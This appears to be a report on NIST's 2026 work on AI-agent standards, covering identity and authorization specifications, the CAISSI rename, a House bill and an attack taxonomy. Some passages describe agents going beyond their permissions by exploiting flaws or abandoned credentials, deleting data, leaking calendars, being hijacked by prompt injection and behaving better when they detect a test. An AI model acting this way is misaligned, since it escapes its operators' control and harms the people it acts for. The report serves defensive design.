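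The case for a stronger American presence is good, but the case for presenting that presence as a contest is weaker. At SC 42 the United States has one vote, the same as China, and needs many other countries to pass anything. At the IETF, delegations cannot vote, and a proposal has to persuade engineers who may work for Huawei, Nokia or themselves. If NIST suggests a sensible limit on how long an agent's token lasts, a European participant who has read CAISI's mission has some reason to ask whom the limit is meant to benefit. The suggestion may still succeed on its merits, but NIST will have to work to prove its good faith.

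China also pursues national advantage but is quieter about it, and the same is probably true of most countries with a large technology industry. Supporters of the tougher language could cite this in its defense. It is a reason to watch what those countries propose, but it does not show that a country wins votes by announcing its ambition.

### How NIST takes part

NIST participates in each body differently. At the IETF, its staff contribute as individual experts, as all participants do. Scott Rose, the lead author of NIST's guide to zero trust, also helped write the IETF's core specifications for protecting the domain name system against forged answers. NIST gave him time and expertise for that work, but his position there gave him no special vote.

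INCITS/AI, a committee of companies, agencies and other organisations, develops the American position at SC 42. NIST's experts argue their case there first, and ANSI then represents the agreed position internationally, so the committee can reject NIST's view before any other country hears it. ANSI has also run SC 42's secretariat since SC 42 began in 2017. The job is administrative and has to be neutral, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States is an outsider in a forum that China dominates.

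The State Department leads the American delegation to ITU-T, and NIST can supply technical advice. Most of the W3C's work on agents is still in community groups, which anyone can join, including NIST staff.

Draft texts may be NIST's most effective tool. A committee without a draft can spend months on the outline, and whoever supplies the first complete text shapes what the others discuss. If NIST wanted every delegated booking to carry the employer's $400 limit in a standard form, its staff could post an Internet-Draft and ask the OAuth group to adopt it, as happened with AIMS in the WIMSE group. For a broader standard on documenting what an agent may do, NIST could collect public comments on a Zero Draft and offer the result to SC 42 through the American committee. In both cases NIST would give up control of the text once the body accepted it, and other participants, including Huawei's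 engineers, could propose changes.

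## NIST's guidance on agent identity (August to October 2026)

On 27 August 2026 the NCCoE published a blog post on how companies give agents access to their systems, the first in a series on agent identity. The second followed on 27 October. NIST began to take positions in the August post, whereas its February concept paper had consisted mostly of questions. Nobody has to follow a blog post, and it has less standing than a guideline such as SP 800-63-4, which goes through public drafts.

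Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who had both worked on the concept paper, based the August post on the public comments and on conversations with companies. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

In the post, NIST argues that companies under pressure to show results from AI are bringing back habits that identity specialists have spent decades trying to end. It warns against five of these habits and names newer specifications that could help. It mentions MCP only in connection with human approval and does not mention A2A.

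### Shared credentials

When an agent and an employee share a password, no one can tell which of them acted. This is especially harmful where a business needs non-repudiation, as in payments and health records. If a customer's agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account, the customer can deny ordering the payment, and the bank has no record to settle the dispute. If several agents share one login, the owner may not know which one to switch off.

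NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates the agent. Inside a company, SPIFFE and OAuth can already do much of this, and two newer efforts build on them.

The first comes from WIMSE, the IETF working group that adopted the AIMS draft. A company often runs programs on its own servers and on two or three cloud services, each with its own way of identifying software. WIMSE is working out how a program in one can prove its identity to a program in another. In the business trip example, the booking agent might run on one cloud service and the expense system on another, and the expense system could still check which program was calling it.

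The second, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, lets an employer's sign-in service vouch for an employee to another company's application. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a signed piece of structured text like the access token in the earlier example.) It works as follows:

1. The employee signs in with the employer as usual.
2. The booking agent asks the employer's sign-in service for an assertion addressed to the travel agency. The service checks whether company policy allows this agent to use the agency.
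3. The agent presents the assertion to the agency's authorization server.
4. That server checks the signature and issues its own access token.

MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension uses this grant so that employees don't have to approve each connection. But the agency must already trust the employer's sign-in service, so the grant does not help two companies that have never dealt with each other.

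Consumers are harder to protect. A shop cannot require a private customer's agent to carry a company identity, and if the agent has the customer's password, the shop may not notice that it is dealing with an agent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators that would let an agent prove its identity and its link to a particular user. NIST describes this work as in its early phases. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) also names GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the biometrics firm iProov among those building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval.

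NIST expects people to go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. A reader from Atsign, a company that sells identity technology for agents, made the same point about businesses in a comment under the post. The reader wrote that the bad practices exist because they were the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon, and that guidance would not change that. This is a fair criticism of a blog post, and it also supports the NCCoE's planned demonstration, since working instructions would make the safer method quicker to set up.

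### Long-lived keys

An API key is a fixed string that gives a program access to a service. Anyone who has the key can use it, often for everything the service offers. A long-lived bearer token may have a narrower scope, but anyone who steals it can use it just as easily.

Agents make the theft of keys more likely because they carry them between tools and across networks. NIST notes that keys also end up unprotected in configuration files, logs and Markdown notes. Many agents exist only briefly, but companies do not always give them credentials that expire as quickly. If a booking agent runs for four minutes with a key that lasts a year, a thief could use the key for the rest of the year after the agent has finished.

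NIST recommends short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a single destination, and suggests protecting them with Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP). DPoP is a sender-constraining method, meaning that a token works only for the client that received it. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one secret and one public. The authorization server records a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. With each request, the client then sends a fresh proof that it has signed with the secret key. In simplified form, the proof contains:

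```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://flights.example.com/mcp",
  "iat": 1772539260,
  "jti": "proof-12",
  "ath": "fingerprint-of-token-77"
}
```

These fields give the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number for the proof and a fingerprint of the access token. The booking server checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the one in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot produce a valid proof.

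DPoP is a slightly awkward fit for MCP because the proof covers the address of a request but not its contents, and an MCP server receives all its tool calls at one address. A proof made for a flight search would therefore also look valid on a booking. To exploit this, an attacker would have to intercept both the token and an unused proof, then act before the proof expired. A server that keeps a record of recent proofs' numbers can refuse a second use. The larger limitation is that the secret key has to be stored somewhere, and if it is in the same folder as the token, a thief can take both.

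On 15 September, NIST (2026) published the final version of its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which were still a draft when the August post appeared.

### Broad access

Moving from API keys to OAuth does not by itself narrow what an agent can do. A company may create one "travel" role that covers searching, booking, refunds and access to everyone's passport details, because one role is easier to manage than four. People also tend to keep old permissions when they change jobs.

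An agent with a broad goal may try many ways to achieve it within seconds, including tools and data that nobody expected it to use, whereas a human employee with too much access usually leaves most of it unused. NIST cites the deletion of whole datasets and codebases as examples of the possible damage. It adds that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a security flaw or find abandoned credentials that give it more access. An old administrator password in a shared folder is a risk even if the company never meant the agent to have it.

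1Password argues that authorization has to adapt in real time as an agent's behaviour changes. Three of the specifications in NIST's post make this more practical, each by addressing a different part of the problem.

Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that the Coalition for Secure AI also recommended, let an agent request exact terms such as a $400 limit. The authorization server must refuse a request whose type it does not support, so it cannot ignore an unsupported price limit and grant general access instead.

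Transaction Tokens preserve the terms of a request as it passes through many programs. When a request enters a company's systems, a central service issues a short-lived signed token with the user's identity, a transaction number and details such as the route and price limit. Each program passes the token on and can check those details. If one program mistakenly sends a $640 charge with a token that limits the price to $400, the payment program can refuse it. The specification covers a single trust domain, usually the systems of one company.

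AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the question that a program puts to a separate service that holds the access rules. Before it sells a ticket, the airline's booking server could send this:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "employee-4821" },
  "action": { "name": "book" },
  "resource": {
    "type": "flight",
    "id": "BOS-ORD-0810",
    "properties": { "price_usd": 640 }
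  },
  "context": { "agent": "airline-agent", "max_price_usd": 400 }
}
```

The rules service replies with `"decision": false`, so the booking server does not sell the ticket. The airline can change its rules in one place without rewriting each application. It can also make a new decision for every action, whereas a scope stays the same until the token expires. AuthZEN standardises the format of the request and the response but leaves the rules to each company, so badly written rules will still produce bad decisions.

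### Agents under a user's local account

Developers often run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, because this is convenient and the agent can reach all their files. The operating system then treats the agent as the developer. The agent can open the same documents, run the same commands and use saved credentials, even if its task is to fix one spreadsheet. The employer may have no central record of the agent, which makes it hard to remove its access later.

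NIST expects local agents to remain in use, even though many people believe cloud services can protect better. It recommends running local agents inside a hardened harness, the program that connects the model to its tools and limits their use. Another option is a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can run code and commands without reaching the rest of it. The travel assistant's sandbox could contain a copy of the travel policy but nothing from the payroll folder.

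*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) describes local agents that operate a web browser as a break with the current model of authorization. Such an agent clicks the same buttons as a person. If the employee has already signed in to the airline's website, the agent can buy a ticket without requesting its own token, so it never makes a Rich Authorization Request for a $400 ticket. The website would first have to recognise that an agent is using the browser, which is why South and colleagues call for robust authentication of web agents.

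### Too much reliance on human approval

NIST accepts a role for human approval, which many companies see as the final safeguard, but warns of consent fatigue. It compares this with a known attack on two-step sign-in, in which an attacker who has stolen a password sends the owner's phone repeated sign-in requests until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks for approval too often can train its user to do the same without any attacker. The company then records an approval that the employee never really considered, which weakens the accountability the approval was supposed to provide.

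A badly designed or malicious server could use MCP's elicitation feature to request the employee's airline password instead of a seat preference. An agent with that password could impersonate the employee. The MCP specification includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but this offers little protection from a server that ignores it.

NIST acknowledges that there may be no standards for this problem, but it mentions AI companies' work on "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of the agent's actions in advance. For the trip, the employee might approve a search of three airlines, one hotel booking and one ticket below $400, so one request for approval could replace five. This should reduce fatigue if the employee reads the plan, but they could approve a long plan without reading it as easily as a short message.

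### How mature the specifications are

A company could adopt some of these specifications at once but would have to wait for others. Their stages in August 2026 were:

| Specification | Problem it addresses | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP | A thief uses a stolen token | Published IETF standard since 2023 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | A scope is too coarse for limits on price or route | Published IETF standard since 2023 |
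| AuthZEN | Every application has its own way to check access rules | Final OpenID Foundation specification since early 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | Limits get lost between programs | Draft in the IETF's OAuth group |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Each connection to another company's application needs separate approval | Draft in the IETF's OAuth group |
| WIMSE | Programs on different systems cannot recognise one another | Drafts in the IETF's WIMSE group |
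| FIDO's work on agents | Consumers lend agents their passwords | Early work |

The finished specifications mostly help one company control access to its own systems. The specifications that carry identity or authority between systems are still drafts. Rich Authorization Requests is a partial exception, because it can express a limit but cannot make the next company honour it. A buyer should ask a vendor which version of a draft its product supports, because products built on different versions may not work together.

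### Three agents and a $400 limit

The $640 ticket in the earlier example came about because the travel agency's agent dropped the $400 limit. If all three companies supported the newer specifications, the booking could go as follows:

1. The employee approves exact terms. The booking agent sends a Rich Authorization Request for one nonstop flight from Boston to Chicago on 9 March, below $400. The employee sees these terms and accepts them.
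2. The booking agent connects to the agency. The employer's sign-in service issues an assertion, which the agent exchanges for a token from the agency. DPoP ties the token to the booking agent's key. The two companies have agreed on how to include the $400 limit.
3. The agency searches for flights. A Transaction Token carries the limit to its fare and payment programs, so none of them can change it unnoticed.
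4. The agency's agent turns to the airline. It has chosen the 08:10 flight at $212, so it requests permission to buy only that seat at that price.
5. The airline checks the purchase. Its booking server sends an AuthZEN request just before the sale, and the rules service refuses any price above $212.

Each agent now has less authority than the one before:

| Who acts | What the person or agent may do |
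|---|---|
| Employee | Book any trip that the travel policy allows |
| Booking agent | Buy one nonstop flight from Boston to Chicago on 9 March for less than $400 |
| Agency's agent | Buy that flight through the agency's own systems |
| Airline's agent | Sell one seat on the 08:10 flight for no more than $212 |

The purchase of the $640 ticket fails at the last step. A hijacked agent also could not book the attacker's flight to Miami, because the employee approved only a flight to Chicago.

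The connection between the agency and the airline is the weak point. The Identity Assertion grant requires both companies to trust the same sign-in service, and the airline may have no relationship with the employer's. The agency's Transaction Token is not valid outside the agency. The employer's limit therefore reaches the airline only if the agency's agent copies it into the new request. If the agent instead uses the agency's ordinary airline account, the airline may receive no limit, as before. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, similarly concludes that OAuth can handle one step of delegation but that longer chains of agents remain an open question.

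Large companies can solve more of this internally. According to Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise*, Uber gives its agents cryptographic identities and exchanges tokens at every step, so that the final tool receives the whole chain of actors, starting with the person. Okta, which sells a product for this purpose, rightly points out that most companies will never have the engineers to build such a system. Uber also had the advantage of controlling its own system, whereas an employer cannot make an airline install the one it uses.

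In a comment on the August post, a reader from the security company Hushmesh pointed out that an agent depends on its operator's servers, administrators and key management, so a company that accepts the agent's credentials has to rely on all of these. In the business trip example, the airline relies on the agency's security and, through the agency, on the employer's. Each additional company adds places where a mistake or break-in could produce a false but correctly signed request. Narrow permissions limit the damage from such a request, but the airline still cannot detect it.

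Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent can act for more than one principal, meaning the person or organisation behind it, within a single task. Suppose the booking agent buys seats for five colleagues, one of whom has a lower spending limit. The agent could make five separate requests but might lose the group fare. If it makes one request for all five, the companies need a rule on whose limit applies, and none of the specifications provides one.

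Even a perfect chain cannot establish that a permitted purchase is the one the employee wanted. Suppose the employee has a meeting in Chicago at noon, and the booking agent chooses a $187 flight at 11:45 because it is cheaper than the one at 08:10. The route, date and price are within the approved terms and all the signatures are valid, but the employee misses the meeting. A stricter request could have included an arrival time if somebody had thought of it in advance.

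### From bad habits to design tenets

In *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy (2026) moved from companies' habits to the design of identity systems. NIST had announced the post in August as a follow-up on principles for "durable agentic design".

Such principles affect MCP and A2A indirectly, because both protocols leave much of the work on identity to other standards. The advice in the August post already implies several demands on an agent protocol, and the two protocols meet them only in part:

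| What the August advice implies for a protocol | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| A request identifies both the agent and the person behind it | Relies on OAuth, whose tokens can name both | Leaves identity to credentials outside its messages |
| A credential works for a short time and at one destination | Requires a token for one server, but the authorization server sets its lifetime | Depends on the login system each company uses |
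| Authority shrinks with each delegation | Bans forwarding a token, but has no standard field for limits such as a price | Can pass a request for permission up the chain, but has no standard field for such limits |
| Users do not give secrets to an agent | Warns against asking for them through elicitation | Advises sending credentials outside the chain of messages |

The third row is the most urgent, because the finished security standards cannot fill that gap alone. The maintainers of MCP and A2A could agree on where a message should carry the terms of a Rich Authorization Request, and on a rule that an agent must refuse a job whose terms it cannot read. This would not require a new kind of token. Airlines and travel agencies would then have to agree on the fields for flights, which may take longer because it involves many more companies.

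### Do permissions control what an agent does?

One reader of the August post rejected its basic approach, arguing that because agents are probabilistic, permissions control what they can access but not what they do with that access. Reyzelman (2026) makes a related criticism in *Intent, Not Identity*, arguing that the identity systems being built for the web will let a website identify a visitor but won't help it decide whether to admit that visitor.

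The noon meeting supports the reader's point, but permissions vary widely in how much they leave to the agent. Permission to "book flights" leaves it thousands of choices, while permission to buy one seat on the 08:10 flight for $212 leaves it almost none. The airline's check is ordinary software, so if it has the correct limit, it refuses a $640 ticket every time, however erratic the model is.

Someone must know enough about the task to write a narrow permission. This is easy for the final purchase but harder for the search before it, when the agent may need to look at dozens of fares and hotels. An employer could let the agent search widely and grant a separate, single-use permission to buy. But wide access is risky even if the agent can only read, since an agent that reads both confidential calendars and outside websites might reveal what is in the calendars to the websites.

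Another reader observed that a company authorizes an agent once, but the agent may later switch tools, find other data or delegate the job. Each step can be authorized while the work as a whole drifts away from what the user wanted. In its comments to NIST, SpruceID (2026) suggested using software to watch for activity outside an agent's task, much as companies watch their networks for intruders, and using the findings to help decide the agent's permissions. If the booking agent opened the payroll folder, for example, it could lose the right to buy tickets until somebody had investigated.

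This is the best reply to the objection, because it allows for the possibility that an agent will misuse a valid permission and gives the company a way to respond. It works well for strange behaviour but poorly for ordinary mistakes. A monitor would not flag a cheap flight to Chicago, but a person might notice the problem if the approval screen showed the arrival time next to the noon meeting. Asking the person once in this way before payment would help more than asking ten times during the search.

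The employer needs a good record of any mistakes that get through. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry groups asked NIST for logs that clearly separate human intent from the agent's execution. If the log included the employee's original request, the employer could see whether the employee forgot to mention the meeting or the agent ignored it.

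## A renamed centre and the Initiative's outputs so far (September to December 2026)

In the two months between the NCCoE's posts on agent identity, the centre that leads the Initiative changed its name, and the White House reportedly planned to take a larger part in running it.

### "Super intelligence" in place of AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The rule applies to official letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other texts whose wording is not set by statute. Existing regulations, contracts and grants do not have to change. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes the immediate change as linguistic.

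The order takes its definition of "super intelligence" from the federal law on AI, so the term covers the same systems as "artificial intelligence". It applies to any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people have set, however capable the system is. This includes a program that suggests hotels from past bookings, as well as the agent that chose the cheap 11:45 flight and made the employee miss a noon meeting.

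Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The White House argues that the old term no longer adequately describes what the most advanced systems can do. This may be true, but agencies must also use the new label for the weakest systems. NIST now uses "SI agents" to mean what it meant by "AI agents" in February. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term "more aspirational than accurate".

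The definition could still change. The order gave the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI. That period ended on 28 November, and there was no public sign of a proposal by early December. Congress would have to pass any new definition. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects that related changes could extend to the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards.

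The main difficulty for standards writers is that almost everyone else still says "AI". Wiley warns that federal terminology may diverge from international standards, industry practice and state law. For example, ISO's terminology standard defines an "AI agent", and its management standard covers "AI systems". A federal department that wants to buy an "SI travel agent" certified to an ISO standard would be wise to add a sentence to the contract saying that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing.

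Federal agencies have not settled on one term either. Giella found both terms on a single State Department web page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

### From CAISI to CAISSI

The centre's old name contained "AI", so the order gave NIST a reason to change it. By 12 October, news reports were using the new name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

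NIST lists much the same duties for the renamed centre as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Lutnick named the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) as the centre's partner on international standards, but the current list mentions only "NIST staff". This probably matters little in practice, since ITL has continued its work on agents.

NIST does not appear to have renamed the Initiative. In early December, the Initiative's entry in NIST's list of the centre's news still referred to "the next generation of AI". This is weak evidence, because the entry dates from the launch and NIST did not have to update it. The Initiative's own page was out of date by the end of March, when it still gave 18 February as its last update and invited replies to the RFI three weeks after the deadline. It is unclear whether NIST has revised the page since.

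NIST was quicker with its general page on AI, which it last modified the day after the order. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) has a new title but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The centre's report numbers have also changed, from labels such as NIST AI 800-4 earlier in 2026 to NIST SP 2400-801 for its latest draft. A company that searches only for "AI agent" or the old report series could therefore miss new guidance.

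### Who runs the centre

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information. A White House official had told the site that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios, who also directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, so around April.

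The White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leadership needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment, and no public confirmation of the move had appeared by early December. Reuters did not name the three officials, so it is unclear whether any of them worked on the Initiative. In late November, NIST's page on the centre listed no director.

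Other officials also had a say in AI policy. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported on 4 October that the Force had no statutory authority. One of its leaders is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump also put in charge of coordinating federal efforts to keep the American lead in AI. CAISSI might therefore have to satisfy the Commerce Department, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton before it published anything sensitive about agents.

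White House involvement could help the Initiative. Guidance on agents has the most force when federal buyers ask for it, and officials close to the president are better placed than NIST to get every department to ask for it. But the reason given for the move concerned AI decisions in general, and CAISSI also has a role in the administration's plans to test the most advanced models before release. Managers worried about dangerous models may have little time for details such as how a booking agent passes on a $400 limit.

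The move could also add to any mistrust NIST's experts meet in international bodies, since the centre would take direction from the White House. The identity work is partly protected from these effects, because the NCCoE belongs to ITL and the reported plan concerned only CAISSI.

### The House bill

CAISSI is based on a Commerce Department decision rather than a law. Lutnick gave the centre a new name and new duties in 2025 without asking Congress, and a later secretary could close it the same way. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would give it a basis in law.

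The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would replace the entire original bill and place a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. Its last clause calls the same body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, apparently a leftover. The Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the director. This would not fit well with management by two White House officials, although the centre would have to consult Kratsios's office and could send recommendations directly to it.

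The centre would help NIST's laboratories develop standards, guidelines and best practices and encourage their voluntary adoption. These would cover testing AI systems and measuring and improving their security and reliability. Work on agents would fit this description, but the bill does not mention agents, protocols or interoperability, so a future director could drop the Initiative without breaking the law.

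One duty would require the centre to assess whether AI developers and evaluators were adopting the standards and what stopped those that were not. This would fill a gap in the Initiative, which has no published measure of success. For example, the centre would be expected to find out if developers were ignoring a guideline on short-lived tokens because it slowed their agents down. The duty covers only organisations able to develop or evaluate the systems concerned, so it would not extend to an airline or hotel that merely deals with agents.

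The bill gives the centre no power to regulate or enforce. The centre could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activity. These protections would give developers more reason to hand over unreleased systems for testing. But the consent rule could hinder the "consumer comparison" that NIST promised in February, because a company with a weak agent could refuse to let the centre publish what it had supplied. The centre could probably avoid this problem by testing products that anyone can buy.

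The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, though Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Its legal basis would expire five years after enactment.

By early December there was no sign that the bill had become law. If it is still not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a member will have to reintroduce it for Congress to consider it again.

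### Promises and results

NIST set no dates for the promises it made at the launch, so none of them is formally late. The table compares them with what was publicly known by early December 2026.

| Promise in February | What had appeared | State |
|---|---|---|
| Gap analyses | None, though CAISI summarised the replies to the RFI in May | Absent |
| Voluntary guidelines | SP 2400-102, a vocabulary of attacks that focuses on agents (9 November) | Draft |
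| Convenings | Plans for listening sessions in three sectors, with no published findings | No published result |
| Work on barriers between protocols | NIST's membership of the AAIF (October) | Begun, no document |
| NSF funding | A call for proposals (February), with no known award to an agent protocol project | Pending |
| Research on agent identity | The concept paper (February) and two blog posts (August and October) | Draft paper and informal advice |
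| Security evaluations | Assessments of individual AI models | Published, but no comparison of agents |

The identity work has gone furthest, with NIST's August post and Booth's October post, but it still lacks the demonstration that the concept paper proposed. The NCCoE does not appear to have published the project description that would let companies sign up to build the demonstration.

NIST also finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September. They are useful for agents, but they cover tokens of every kind and NIST had published the draft before the Initiative began, so counting them as a result of the Initiative would be generous.

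The lack of a gap analysis is more surprising, because NIST already has much of the material. It has the replies to the RFI and the concept paper, and its August post pairs problems with specifications. A gap analysis would also name the problems that no specification solves, such as how to convey an employer's price limit to an airline that has no contract with the employer. The IETF and the AAIF could then decide which of them should take up each problem.

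### A shared vocabulary for attacks on agents

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released the first public draft of SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning, A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how AI models learn and process data, and of defences against them. The draft focuses on agents. Comments are due by 18 December.

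The draft matters to the Initiative mainly because it gives standards writers common terms. Some engineers use "prompt injection" only for hidden instructions, while others also use it for direct attacks. If MCP's maintainers and an IETF working group each promise protection against "prompt injection", a buyer cannot tell whether they mean the same attack.

NIST classifies attacks by features such as the stage at which they occur and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The draft has a glossary and a new index of attacks on agents, so other documents can cite a particular entry. MCP's maintainers could state that a rule addresses one listed attack and leaves another to the host. A test laboratory could cite the same entry when reporting how often the attack succeeded against an agent. NIST says it intends the terms to inform other standards and future practice guides.

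The taxonomy of attacks partly meets Anthropic's request that NIST begin with shared definitions, but it has no obvious place for harm that occurs without an attacker, which Anthropic also raised. Companies that want to compare such failures will need definitions from elsewhere.

The new federal vocabulary is a small obstacle because NIST writes of "Agentic SI Systems", a phrase that the IETF, SC 42 and the AAIF do not use. These bodies can use NIST's names for the attacks and keep their own term for the systems. But they would be wise to wait for the final text, since NIST may rename or move entries after reading the comments.

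### Tests of models and tests of agents

CAISSI's own recent work has mostly been on other topics, which fit its wider duties, but little of it helps an employer choose an AI travel agent. According to NIST's list, the centre has assessed several Chinese models since the launch, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Z.ai's GLM-5. It has also issued practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation. SP 2400-801, open for comment until 22 February 2027, is about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system.

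A model assessment would give that employer some useful information, such as whether the underlying model tends to obey hidden instructions. But it would not cover the software around the model, so a buyer needs a test of the finished products.

Such a test is hard to do well. If 12 of 100 hijacking attempts succeed against one agent and 15 of 100 against another, the difference could easily be chance, and a buyer who paid more for the first agent might gain nothing. The centre's NIST AI 800-3, published after the launch, recommends that evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. The centre has also written about agents that cheat on evaluations. An agent that recognises a test could behave more carefully than it would on a real booking.

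NIST has at least one way to get evaluations to buyers. Since the launch, the centre has signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's purchasing, to help evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a government platform. If those evaluations were extended to finished agents, departments could compare agents before buying them.

No comparable route is visible for protocols. NIST has not published a list of the barriers it promised to reduce, or a test of whether two companies' agents can complete a job together. Its seat in the AAIF gives it access to the people who could build such a test. A modest start would be to test a booking between one AI travel agent and one hotel's AI agent, both advertised as supporting A2A, and publish where it fails.
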